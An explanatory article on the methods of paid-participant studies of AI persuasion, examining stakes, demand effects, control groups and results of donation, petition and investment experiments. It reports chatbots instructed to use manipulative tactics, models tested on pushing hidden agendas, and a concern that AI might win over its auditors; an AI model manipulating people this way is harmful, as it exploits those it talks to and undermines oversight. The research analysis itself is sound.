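# Stakes, incentives and demand characteristics in paid-participant studies of AI persuasion

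## What a paid-participant study of AI persuasion is

A paid-participant study of AI persuasion is an experiment in which researchers pay people to talk with an AI system and measure whether the conversation changes what they think or do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment. The researchers promised each participant a £1 bonus, then had a chatbot try to persuade them to give it to the charity Save the Children. Participants who talked with this chatbot gave about 21 pence more, on average, than those who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

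Such a figure may not carry over to fraud, because a study participant and the target of a scam are in very different positions at every step of the study. Still, a system that can talk a stranger out of a bonus might also talk one out of their savings, and Hackenburg and colleagues name scams among the possible misuses of persuasive AI.

### The steps of a study

Researchers usually recruit through an online platform such as Prolific or MTurk, where people answer surveys and do small tasks for money, and then screen the people who sign up. For two experiments on petitions and donations in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited only UK adults fluent in English and excluded anyone who failed a bot check or an attention check, which left 14,779 people. The researchers therefore know how many people the persuader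 approached, whereas outsiders seldom know how many people received a scam message and ignored it. Participants have also volunteered to spend a quarter of an hour in a chat for pay, and people who would never do so may respond differently.

Participants next read and agree to a consent form. These forms vary considerably in how much they disclose. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of AI assistants with hidden incentives, used a form that included the line "we will not describe all study details up front". Participants in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) read that some of the information might be inaccurate. Those in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of phishing (messages that pose as genuine to extract a click or a password), learned beforehand that the messages were simulated and came from an AI. Unlike the targets of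 a scam, participants who read even the vaguest of these forms know that they are taking part in research, so even suspicious participants have good reason to think that nothing very bad can follow.

Participants' pay comes in two parts. Basic pay covers their time, at about £12 an hour in both sets of experiments by Hackenburg's teams and £9 an hour in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of how tailored and friendly answers affect trust in a chatbot. The bonus is extra money that the researchers promise and may later invite the participant to give up or risk. It ranged from 50p to £4 in the petition experiments and reached £20 in an early test. The stake is what a participant can gain or lose, in money or otherwise, by the choice under study. Here the researchers limit the stake in advance. It is also a windfall from them, which people may part with more easily than money they earned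 or already owned. The target of a scam, by contrast, can lose both savings and borrowed money.

Most studies also need a cover story, a false or partial account of their purpose that is maintained until the study ends. The largest example is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers told participants in the finance experiments that they were trying out a new AI investment platform, and let those in the public policy experiments believe that local civic non-profits were partners in the research. The funds and the non-profits were fictitious. The researchers forbade participants to leave the browser window so that nobody could look up the non-profits. This removed a defence that targets of real scams often have, which is to search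 for the name or ring a friend.

A cover story also makes it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expect or want, as long as they believe it. Any study contains cues about this, which psychologists call demand characteristics, and the change in behaviour that these cues cause is a demand effect. A participant who guesses that the researchers hope to see money change hands may go along to please them, or may refuse on principle.

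A computer then randomly assigns participants to a persuader or a control condition. Because assignment is random, a difference in what the groups do afterwards is evidence of the persuader's effect. Real scam cases have no such comparison group. Control conditions vary between studies. Hackenburg's teams used a chat with an AI about a neutral topic. Akbulut and colleagues used flip cards that argued for one side, so their results show what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading material, which is a harder test. They note that the cards worked unusually well in the health experiments, and that this may partly explain why the chatbot looked weaker there.

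The conversations are short, whereas a criminal can keep one going for weeks. In the donation experiment they had a median length of five turns and ten minutes, and Akbulut and colleagues required at least five turns. Paid participants also give the chatbot attention that a scammer would have to work to get. In the petition paper, Hackenburg and colleagues call this a degree of captive attention and doubt that anyone could easily obtain it at scale outside a paid survey. Researchers also often restrain the persuader in ways a criminal would not. The chatbot in *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) pressed people to donate to an invented wildlife charity but had to remain respectful, and in one of the two AI conditions at Google DeepMind, the model had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive.

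After measuring the outcome, researchers usually debrief participants by explaining what the study was about and correcting anything false, whereas the victim of a real scam may find out late or never. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while a persuader tried to steer their answers. At the end, they learned whether the persuader had been a human or an AI and which answers were right. *Personalized to Persuade* is an exception. Its researchers never told participants that the assistant had been instructed to argue that expert estimates of a risk were exaggerated. They judged the danger low because the city, its flood barrier and the budget were all fictional.

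### Attitude, intention and action

"Persuaded" can mean at least three things in these studies. An attitude is what a person says they believe or favour, usually on a numerical scale. A stated intention is what they say they would do, and saying it takes nothing from them. A costly action takes something from them, such as money, effort or personal details.

Akbulut and colleagues measured all three. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then said whether they would, for example, sign a petition or talk to a financial adviser, and finally decided what to do with real bonus money, or what they took to be real bonus money. Researchers call this last kind of design incentive-compatible because participants believe the choice has consequences for them, and so have reason to choose what they really prefer. Beliefs differed between the AI conditions and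 the flip cards in finance, public policy and health (in health not always in the AI's favour), but the money decision differed only in finance. In finance, participants were betting an extra £1, which could become £2 if the chosen strategy did well and would shrink to 50p if it did badly. In public policy they could donate the money, and in health they could spend it on a trial of a food supplement. Chatbots may be better at persuading people to bet money for profit than to donate it, though the experiments differed in too many other ways to establish that.

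The petition experiments bear on the same point more directly because they measured a real action. Participants who said they were willing to sign had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the campaign, and the researchers counted only those who finished. Conversations with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the chatbot that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 AI conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies of the second. With so few data points, a moderate correlation is still possible, though a separate comparison also suggests that the two effects differ. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the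 eight strategies at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures.

What a person says they will do can also differ from what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Those who received advice stated a non-binding preference, discussed it with ChatGPT or another person, and then made a final decision that the researchers would carry out if they won. The researchers also assured everyone that the study involved no deception. Neither kind of advice changed the final decision. That is the outcome that matters for anyone interested in scams, because a fraudster gains nothing if the victim agrees but doesn't act.

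### Three uses of a result

Suppose that 40 of every 100 participants give up their bonus after talking with chatbot A, 35 after talking with chatbot B, and 25 after a neutral chat. The compliance rate is the share of participants in a condition who do what the persuader asks, so the rates here are 40, 35 and 25 per cent. A researcher can use these rates in three ways. The first is to rank A above B as a persuader. The second is to estimate a treatment effect, the difference in compliance rate between a persuader's condition and the control condition (the neutral chat), which is 15 percentage points for A. The third and most ambitious is to predict that about 40 per cent of people outside the study would hand over money to a chatbot like A.

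The donation experiment supports the first two uses. The AI ranked above professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, raising 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the treatment effect was 21.3 points for the AI and 6.6 for the canvassers. Each point is an average of one extra penny per participant, not one percent of participants. The share of participants who gave anything was only 6.0 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and much of the AI's lead came from larger gifts by those who gave. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, which is correct as a ratio of treatment effects but does not mean that three times as many people gave.

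Akbulut and colleagues report most of their effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people who comply divided by the number who do not. These are even harder to use in a forecast. An odds ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, or from 50 per cent to 67 per cent. Forecasting how many people a scam would catch therefore requires the starting rate, which depends on the setting of the study.

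Ranking persuaders depends least on the study setting, but it still depends on it somewhat. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, its lead over champion debaters they had coached for the task fell from 4.1 points to zero. That test concerned policy attitudes, so the result may not apply where money is involved. Still, a chatbot posing as a human on a messaging app would presumably have to write at close to human speed, and might lose part of its advantage as a result.

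### Why the losses stay small

Researchers could make the stakes more realistic only by letting people lose something that matters to them, and research ethics forbids it. Akbulut and colleagues cite the Belmont Report, a US national commission's 1979 statement of principles for research on human beings, for the view that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible. They instead used a low-level, merely apparent harm as an indicator of larger ones, and they acknowledge the limitation that participants' choices carry incentives but there is no real-world harm. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) derives several conditions for using deception in security research from the Belmont Report, its counterpart for computing (the Menlo Report) and the US rules on waiving consent. The value of the study must warrant the deception, and no deception is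 justified if bystanders would be significantly harmed.

An ethics committee will approve a study in which participants give up a bonus, but not one in which they lose their rent money. Participants who signed the petitions also gave a campaign group their real names and email addresses, which they had before the study began. This is closer to what phishing victims give up than a donated bonus is, although the campaign group was legitimate.

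### Why developers and governments run them

Some AI developers run these studies because they have promised to watch for persuasive capability. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers that its safety framework tracks, and version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists it. The company's definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in both the petition and the donation experiments. The concerns behind the donation paper include disinformation, scams and the possibility that an AI system might one day win over the people who audit it.

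Cheaper tests exist, but they leave out human participants. Akbulut and colleagues used an AI judge to count manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the public policy conversations. The judge found them in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when the model had been told to use them and in 8.8 per cent when it had not. Yet participants in the two conditions changed their beliefs and behaviour to a similar degree, so counting tactics alone would have suggested a large difference in danger that did not appear in the participants. Simulated users also seem an unsafe substitute, since the model used more of these tactics in synthetic conversations than with real participants.

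Google DeepMind (2026) presented its nine experiments as simulations of misuse in high-stakes environments. The subjects were serious, but a British participant could give away at most £3. People may comply more readily when the sum is small and wasn't their own money to begin with, in which case the studies overstate the risk from real scams. The studies may also understate that risk, because a brief and fairly polite conversation may limit what the persuader can do. Susceptibility, meaning how likely a person is to be moved by a persuasion attempt in a given setting, could therefore be higher or lower in a different setting. It is unclear which error is larger, and whether the answer is the same for the ranking of the persuaders, the size of a treatment effect and the share of people who would pay a real scammer.

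## How pay, small stakes and a guessed aim can bias a result

People often do things for a researcher that they would not do for anyone else. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, the psychiatrist Martin Orne (1962) described how acquaintances who had agreed to do an experimenter a favour typically replied "Why?" when asked to do five push-ups. Another group, who had agreed to take part in a short experiment, typically replied "Where?" to the same request.

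In another trial, the experimenter gave each person about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, and said he would return eventually. He gave up after five and a half hours, before they did. People kept working for hours even when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. Afterwards, they said the task must have been an endurance test or something similar. These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, so they illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it.

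Orne thought that participants assume an experiment has a legitimate purpose and want to be a "good subject" by helping to confirm the hypothesis, so they look for signs of what it is. These signs, called demand characteristics, include rumours, the way the researchers recruit and the procedure itself. Anyone who takes the same test twice, with something in between, can tell that the researchers expect a change. The before-and-after ratings that Akbulut and colleagues collected are a sign of this kind.

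Participants who guessed the aim may not say so when asked afterwards. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" in which participants keep quiet because knowing too much might disqualify them, and researchers don't press because they would lose the data.

*Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments* (Zizzo, 2009) separated social demand effects from purely cognitive ones. Social effects arise when participants want to please the researchers, and cognitive effects when they are only trying to work out what an unfamiliar task calls for. A donation form shown after ten minutes of talk about a children's charity could prompt both.

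### A rule for when people comply

Economists have a convenient way of putting such motives next to money. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, treat the value of a choice as the sum of its effect on a person's wealth and a moral part. The moral part depends on the harm to others, on social norms and on who is watching. For a request that might be a scam, the same approach gives a simple rule. A person complies if

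expected benefit + goodwill > perceived chance of fraud × loss.

The expected benefit is what the person hopes to gain, including the satisfaction of helping a charity. Goodwill is the wish to oblige whoever is asking or whoever is running the study. The right-hand side is the loss the person would suffer from a fraud, weighted by how likely they think a fraud is, plus the amount of any donation, which they give up even if the charity is genuine.

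In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) model participants' goodwill towards researchers as how much participants care about pleasing the researchers, multiplied by how confident they are about which choice would do so. There is therefore no demand effect if participants don't care or have no idea what the researchers want. In a task that paid people for effort, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that pleasing the researchers was worth about as much as a 20 per cent rise in the incentive.

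Suppose a message asks for card details, and a fraudster who got them would take £200. A participant who receives it on a trusted research platform might put the chance of fraud at 0.1 per cent, an expected loss of 20p. If the same person received it at home from an unknown sender, they might put the chance at 30 per cent, an expected loss of £60. If the benefit and the goodwill together are worth £1 to them, they comply in the study and ignore the message at home. They would comply at home only if they thought the chance of fraud was below 0.5 per cent.

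The participant in this example is right to trust a research platform and distrust unsolicited messages, because the platform is safer. A high compliance rate in a study may therefore reflect well-founded trust rather than gullibility, which would make it weak evidence of how the same people would treat a stranger.

A scammer can also raise the left-hand side. If the target thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of fraud, a promised gain of £100 has an expected value of £70, which exceeds the expected loss of £60. A threat, such as arrest or a frozen bank account, has a similar effect because it makes refusing look worse. Few people do such sums. The rule is useful mainly for working out which features of a study raise or lower compliance.

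### What pushes compliance up

Trust in the platform lowers the perceived chance of fraud, and in the example it accounts for nearly all the difference. Google tested whether its models could talk participants into actions that served a hidden agenda, and every model succeeded with some participants. The technical report on one of these models, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives "the trusted setting of a study on Prolific" as the likely explanation.

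Workers may also fear that the researchers will reject their work. On MTurk, a rejected worker loses the payment and gets a lower approval rating, which researchers use to decide whom to admit. De Quidt and colleagues, for example, required a rating above 95 per cent and more than 500 completed tasks. A worker who is unsure whether refusing a request counts as doing the job badly has a reason to say yes. Under the rule this motive counts as goodwill, although it might be more accurate to call it prudence.

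Donating from a windfall bonus may feel like a smaller loss, and some studies have removed the cost altogether. Participants in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (2024) read that a chatbot would try to persuade them to donate to Save the Children, that this was a role play and that no money would go to the charity. The researchers asked them to think seriously about how much they would give. When participants know the aim and pay nothing, slight goodwill is enough for them to agree to donate.

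The same participants had to reply to the chatbot eleven times before they received their completion code. Such a rule guarantees the chatbot captive attention, which it would seldom get outside a study.

Participants usually cannot check a claim or consult anyone. Levitt and List mention the lack of advice from friends or experts as one reason laboratory behaviour may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. In the rule, the perceived chance of fraud therefore stays at the participant's initial estimate, although a quick search might have raised it.

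Studies that ask for charitable donations have an additional source of bias, because people tend to be more generous when they know that someone is watching. Levitt and List describe an experiment in which people divided $10 with a stranger. When the experimenter could see the choices, 22 of 48 people gave at least $3, compared with 12 of 77 when the experimenter could not. They add that other researchers' data cast doubt on this result. In another study they cite, people gave 60 per cent of their experimental money to charities they had never given to before.

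An investment has much less of this moral pull. Levitt and List's example of a choice with no moral component is choosing between a stock index and a bond index, which closely resembles the finance task at Google DeepMind. Scrutiny should therefore inflate donations more than investments, and a donation study may be a more misleading guide to an investment scam than an investment study.

### What pushes compliance down

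People in a study are also on their guard. Levitt and List report that when researchers asked high school students how a typical participant is expected to behave in a psychology experiment, over 70 per cent chose characteristics labelled "cooperative" and "alert". Cooperation would raise compliance, but alertness could lower it, especially if participants suspect that the study is testing whether they can spot a trick.

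Participants who have been deceived before may be more suspicious. *Experimental methods* (Gneezy, 2026), a critical review of the rules that experimental economists follow, describes a study in which researchers deceived some participants and told them so afterwards. Significantly fewer of them came back for a later study, and many who did behaved differently. Most persuasion studies with a cover story end in a debriefing, so regular participants have had many chances to learn that researchers mislead them.

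Suspicion could raise or lower the compliance rate, depending on what the participant disbelieves. A participant who suspects that the charity is invented has less reason to donate, while one who suspects that the bonus is invented has less reason to keep it and might give it all away to look generous.

An obvious aim can also bias a result. Orne thought that cues are most powerful when they convey an experiment's purpose without making it plain. He suggested that participants who become fully aware of what the researchers expect may try so hard to be honest that they become biased in the opposite direction. De Quidt and colleagues looked for people who reacted this way in their online experiments, and classed only about 5 per cent of participants as strict defiers.

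A study chatbot that is allowed to offer only a small bonus cannot promise a fortune or threaten an arrest, so the left-hand side of the rule stays small. It also cannot spend weeks befriending the participant, which would add goodwill and make fraud seem less likely. These omissions matter most for scams that rely on a long relationship or on panic, and least for a single request to click on a link.

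The people most at risk may also be missing from these studies. Levitt and List quote a review that found research volunteers are typically younger, better educated and of higher occupational status than other people. Persuasion studies often also screen volunteers for language and attention, so someone who is confused or seriously ill is unlikely to get through, whereas scammers can seek out such people. Selection may also bias results the other way, because volunteers may be unusually cooperative. Some sports-card dealers who had declined to join a laboratory experiment later treated the researchers' undercover buyers at a trade show less generously than dealers who had joined did, although the difference was not statistically significant.

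A sum that looks trivial to researchers may matter to a low-paid worker. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), MTurk workers received $2 for a task of about 15 minutes, and the researchers told them that any donation would come out of that payment. A worker who donated $1 was giving up half the pay for work already under way, rather than part of a windfall. A low-paid worker might refuse a chatbot's request for $1 but still fall for a scam that promised a well-paid job.

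### Rates and differences

All of this concerns how many people comply. A treatment effect can survive quite severe distortion because it is a difference between two groups in the same study. De Quidt and colleagues break it down into parts. Applied to a persuasion study, their equation becomes

measured effect = true effect + (bias in the AI condition − bias in the control condition).

Suppose that 30 per cent of participants comply with an AI persuader and 12 per cent comply in the control condition, a measured effect of 18 percentage points. The error in that figure depends on how much of the compliance in each condition came from goodwill towards the researchers.

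| Points added by goodwill | AI condition without goodwill | Control condition without goodwill | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| 10 in both conditions | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| 10 with the AI, 2 in control | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

If goodwill added 10 points to both conditions, the treatment effect is correct but the compliance rate is too high, since only 20 per cent of people would have complied without the goodwill. A researcher who only wanted to know whether the AI persuades people could ignore this, but one forecasting compliance elsewhere would overestimate it by half. If goodwill added 10 points with the AI and only 2 in the control condition, the treatment effect is wrong too, because 8 of its 18 points are due to goodwill.

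Bias that differs between conditions can produce an apparent effect where none exists. De Quidt and colleagues imagine two versions of a game in which people divide $10 with another participant. Without demand effects, people would give $4 in both. In one version, however, they infer that the researchers hope for generosity and give $5, and in the other they infer that the researchers hope for selfishness and give nothing. The researchers would measure a difference of $5 where the true difference is zero. Zizzo argues that demand effects are usually a problem only if they push results in the direction that the researchers' hypothesis predicts.

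Bias that adds the same number of points to both conditions leaves the difference in points unchanged, but it changes the odds ratio, the measure Akbulut and colleagues report. In the example where goodwill adds 10 points to both conditions, the true odds ratio is about 12, but the measured one is about 3.1. An odds ratio can therefore understate the persuader's effect.

Goodwill can also bias the two conditions by different amounts, even when it is equally strong in both. Under the choice rule, goodwill worth 20p changes the decisions only of people who would otherwise have fallen less than 20p short of agreeing. After a chat with an AI that argues well, 10 people in every 100 may be that close, compared with only 2 in every 100 after a neutral chat. Goodwill then adds 10 percentage points to agreement in the first condition and 2 in the second, as in the bottom row of the table. The 8-point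 difference is included in the measured effect, but it depends on both the persuader and the study setting, so it would disappear outside the study.

Tests with online participants have mostly found small demand effects. De Quidt (2018), the published version of the paper on bounding demand, reports bounds that average 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices ordinarily vary). *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found that telling participants the hypothesis changed their beliefs about it but not their behaviour. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. But good design is harder when the treatment is itself an attempt to persuade.

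### What the control group is asked

Researchers commonly hide their hypothesis by showing each participant only one condition. This works less well in a persuasion study, because the persuasive argument itself reveals the intended answer. Someone who sees a donation form right after a chatbot has argued for Save the Children can easily guess which answer the researchers are interested in. The same form gives much less away after a chat about a neutral topic, in which the participant wasn't asked for anything. Demand is therefore probably greater in the persuasion condition, and comparing it with the neutral chat cannot cancel it out.

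Sometimes the persuader invokes the researchers. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) reprints conversations from PersuasionForGood, an older collection of chats in which one person asks another to donate to Save the Children. In one, the persuader says the researchers are looking for people to donate part of their payment. The persuader later says they suspect the researchers will ask about the amount in the next part of the study, and the other person offers five dollars. It is impossible to tell how far that offer was meant to help the charity rather than to satisfy the researchers.

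A request-only control would help to separate the effect of being asked from the effect of what else the AI says. Participants in the control group receive the same request, in the same setting and for the same charity, but no arguments. Suppose that 12 per cent comply after a neutral chat, 19 per cent after a bare request and 30 per cent after a conversation with the AI. Being asked then accounts for 7 of the 18 percentage points, and whatever else the AI said accounts for the other 11.

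Only part of the 7 points is bias, because real scammers also make requests and some people say yes to anyone who asks. A researcher measuring the AI's skill as a persuader should subtract all 7 points. One measuring the total effect of a scam message should subtract only the part that comes from being in a study, which a request-only control cannot identify.

In 2024, Google promised participants a £20 bonus and tested whether its models could persuade them to give some of it to charity. Participants in the baseline condition had no conversation and were just asked how much they would like to donate. *Gemma 2* reports no significant difference between that baseline and any of the models. If being asked directly raises donations, a neutral chat would have been an easier baseline to beat, and the models might have looked persuasive.

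Those models are now old, and the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that newer ones add something. Some of their AI's 21.3-point lead over the neutral chat may be due to the request alone. But participants who met a canvasser could guess the aim just as easily. Demand is therefore a less likely explanation for the AI's 14.7-point lead over the canvassers, unless people feel more obliged to an AI than to a human.

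The ratio between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is much less secure than the gap between them. If being asked accounted for 5 points in both conditions, the AI's effect would fall from 21.3 to 16.3 points and the canvassers' from 6.6 to 1.6. The gap would still be 14.7 points, but the AI would be about ten times as effective as the canvassers instead of about three times.

The one-sided flip cards that Akbulut and colleagues used fall between a neutral chat and a full conversation. Participants who read them faced the same request for money as those who talked with the AI, so both groups could guess which outcome the researchers favoured. But only the AI group could have felt obliged to a polite conversation partner.

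A more closely matched control would be a chatbot that talks about something neutral for as long as the persuader does, then makes the request once in the persuader's words. Participants in both conditions would do the same amount of work for their bonus and get the same request from a chatbot. They would also trust the platform equally, and that trust could still make the compliance rate far too high in both conditions.

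## Experiments in which an AI asks paid participants for money

Four sets of experiments measure how much a conversation with an AI leads paid participants to part with money. Google's models asked participants for a donation in 2024, as did the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 donation experiment. In the petition experiments and those at Google DeepMind, the AI argued for something else, such as a petition or an investment fund, and the researchers brought up money afterwards. These last two sets test whether persuasion on one subject also affects spending, so they differ from scams, in which the scammer asks for the money.

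| Experiment | Money at stake | What the AI argued for | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | £20 bonus | A large donation | The request with no chat | No significant difference |
| Google DeepMind, public policy | £3, $3 or ₹180 bonus | A view on a policy | One-sided flip cards | 15% donated, against 12% (not significant) |
| Google DeepMind, finance | An extra £1, $1 or rupee equivalent | One of two funds | One-sided flip cards | 60–62% invested, against 52% |
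| Google DeepMind, health | £3, $3 or ₹180 bonus | One of two food supplements | One-sided flip cards | 10–11% paid for a trial, against 10% (not significant) |
| First petition experiment | Bonus of 50p to £4 | Signing a petition | Neutral chat | 4.9 points more of the bonus donated |
| Donation experiment | £1 bonus | A gift to Save the Children | Neutral chat | 21.3 points more of the bonus donated |

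### Google's £20 bonus

The oldest of these tests had the largest bonus. Google ran it alongside others with suspicious links, unknown code and false quiz answers.

Mean gifts ranged from £2.61 to £4.10, or about 13 to 20 per cent of the bonus, across four models and a group given only a plain request. Google found no significant difference between any model and the plain request. However, the 95 per cent confidence intervals extended between 70p and £1.07 either side of each mean, so two groups would have had to differ by roughly £1.15 to £1.50, or 6 to 7 per cent of the bonus, for the difference to be significant. An effect of 4.9 points, as in the first petition experiment, would probably have gone undetected. An effect as large as the AI's in the donation experiment would have been worth over £4 per person and hard to miss. The test is therefore good evidence that the models of 2024 had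 no effect that large on these participants, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

How much people give also depends heavily on the kind of money involved. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), participants entered a raffle for $10, and a chatbot asked how much of the prize they would give to an animal charity. They pledged $8.66 on average, with about 82 per cent pledging the whole prize and 5 per cent pledging nothing. Pledging a prize that one will probably not win costs little. If one of 40 entrants wins, pledging the whole prize costs each entrant 25 cents on average. Because so many participants already pledged the maximum, even a much better persuader could hardly raise the total.

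The raffle participants also had to name their figure to the chatbot that was asking for the money. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, which took donations out of people's pay, participants confirmed the final amount privately after the chat, and it could differ from what they had promised the chatbot. This makes it easier to back out, as people often do once a salesperson has gone. Scammers try to prevent that, for example by keeping the victim on the phone until the transfer has gone through, so a study with private confirmation may underestimate how much people would lose to a scam.

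### Invented charities, funds and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with and without instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the public policy experiments, participants discussed a proposal, such as allowing the police to use live facial recognition, and could then give some or all of their bonus, in steps of 10 per cent, to a non-profit that campaigned on the issue. One of these non-profits, the Digital Liberties Coalition, did not exist. This is the closest of the experiments to charity fraud, because participants agreed to give a fictitious organisation money they believed was theirs.

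Of the participants who read the flip cards, 12.1 per cent gave money, compared with 14.7 per cent of those who chatted with the AI when it had manipulative instructions and 14.6 per cent when it did not. Both AI groups had an odds ratio of 1.25 relative to the flip cards, and neither difference was significant after Akbulut and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The data are compatible with anything from no difference to a rise of about 5 percentage points. Pooling the two AI groups gives a difference that would pass the usual threshold for significance if it were the only one tested.

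Even a real gap would be hard to interpret. The researchers always offered a non-profit that shared the participant's final view of the policy, and they describe the measure as giving to an organisation that matches the persuader's goal. A chatbot that changes opponents' minds therefore raises the number of donations counted, even if it makes nobody more generous. About 31 per cent of opponents changed sides after reading the cards, compared with 46 to 49 per cent after talking with the AI. If everyone who started on the persuader's side stayed there, and people on both sides were equally willing to donate, these switches alone would account for roughly half the gap.

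In finance, the AI did have a significant effect on money. Participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and the AI or the cards argued for one of the two. The researchers then locked in each participant's choice and revealed an extra £1, which the participant could keep or invest in the same way. At least some of the £1 was invested by 52.1 per cent of participants after the cards, 59.9 per cent after a chat with the AI (odds ratio 1.38 relative to the cards), and 62.3 per cent when the AI had manipulative instructions (odds ratio 1.52). The difference between the two versions of the AI was not significant.

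But investing the £1 was a good bet. The researchers said they would run each strategy through past market data (a "Historical Market Replay"). The £1 would double if the strategy gained more than 5 per cent, halve if it lost more than 5 per cent and otherwise stay the same. If the £1 had an even chance of doubling or halving, it would be worth £1.25 on average. Anyone who had chosen only the safe fund faced even less risk. Its description for British and American participants gave a gain of about 8 per cent in a good year and a loss of about 2 per cent in a bad one, so by those figures the £1 would double in a good year and stay the same in a bad one.

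No replay took place, but participants did not know that, and most would have been sensible to invest. The AI may therefore have raised the share who invested partly by helping people understand the funds. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation let participants engage more deeply with the technical details than the cards did. An investment scam, by contrast, depends on people accepting a bet that is far worse than it looks, so fewer people should take the bet if a chatbot explains it well.

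In the health experiments, participants chose between two invented supplements and could then spend some or all of their bonus on a trial. A fifth of the bonus bought three days and all of it bought seven. After seeing the cards, 9.7 per cent paid, compared with 9.9 and 11.0 per cent after talking to the AI. The small difference may be due more to the model than to the participants. They found it more repetitive, less knowledgeable and less helpful on health than on finance or policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safeguards on medical topics made it less engaging, though a criminal could choose a model with weaker safeguards.

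### How the cover story affected the results

In the finance and health experiments, the cover story told participants they were testing a new platform. This gave them an innocent reason to talk to a chatbot about money, but also a task. The instructions introduced the extra £1 with the words "To test the platform, as part of this study", so a conscientious tester might invest it just to see the feature work. That would help explain why over half the finance participants invested even after the cards, while only about one in eight participants in the policy experiments donated. The attractive odds may be another reason. Since both finance groups read the same instructions, this kind of goodwill inflates the rate of investment more than the difference between the groups.

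The supposed partnership with non-profits in the policy experiments meant that the researchers were in effect vouching for an organisation nobody had heard of, an endorsement a scammer would have to fake.

The ban on leaving the browser window protected this story, because a search for the Digital Liberties Coalition might well have turned up no sign of the charity. Some people would presumably then have kept their money. It is impossible to tell how many, because the ban also removed the evidence of who would have checked. Researchers could find out by allowing and recording searches, and by giving the invented charity the sort of website a fraudster would build. This design would measure a persuader's effect on people who can still protect themselves by checking.

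The stakes also differed between countries. At market exchange rates, £3 is worth about $4 and ₹180 about $2, although wages and prices are much lower in India. Akbulut and colleagues give the Indian sum for the investment as ₹180 when describing their method, but it is ₹60 in the instructions they reprint. In those instructions, Indian participants were also warned that they could lose "part or all" of the money, while British and American participants were told they could lose half.

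Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to pay in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. American participants were more likely than British ones to donate. These comparisons combine the AI and card groups, so they don't show where the AI was more persuasive. They also can't separate national differences from differences in what the bonus was worth.

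### A bonus that varied from 50p to £4

Of the four experiments, only the first petition experiment randomly varied the size of the bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 8,000 people a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4. Participants chatted about one of eight real petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs, and could then donate any part of the bonus to the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked with a persuasive AI gave 8p more than those who had a neutral chat, or 4.9 per cent more of the bonus. With the £2 and £4 bonuses, the difference was 12p.

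These figures help show whether a persuader adds a fixed sum or a fixed share to what people give, which matters for scams. The extra gift should be the same few pence at every bonus size if the AI only prompted a token gesture, but should grow with the bonus if the AI made people willing to give a larger part of whatever they had. The extra gift averaged 8p overall and 12p for the larger bonuses, which implies about 4p for the smaller ones, assuming equal numbers of people at each bonus size.

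| | 50p and £1 bonuses | £2 and £4 bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if the AI adds a fixed sum | 8p | 8p |
| Expected if the AI adds a fixed share | about 4p | about 15p |
| Result | about 4p (implied) | 12p |

The result is much closer to a fixed share, about 5 per cent of the smaller bonuses and 4 per cent of the larger ones. Because the figures are rounded to the nearest penny, the share could be constant or falling slowly. Within this range, there is no sign that people became immune to persuasion as the bonus grew.

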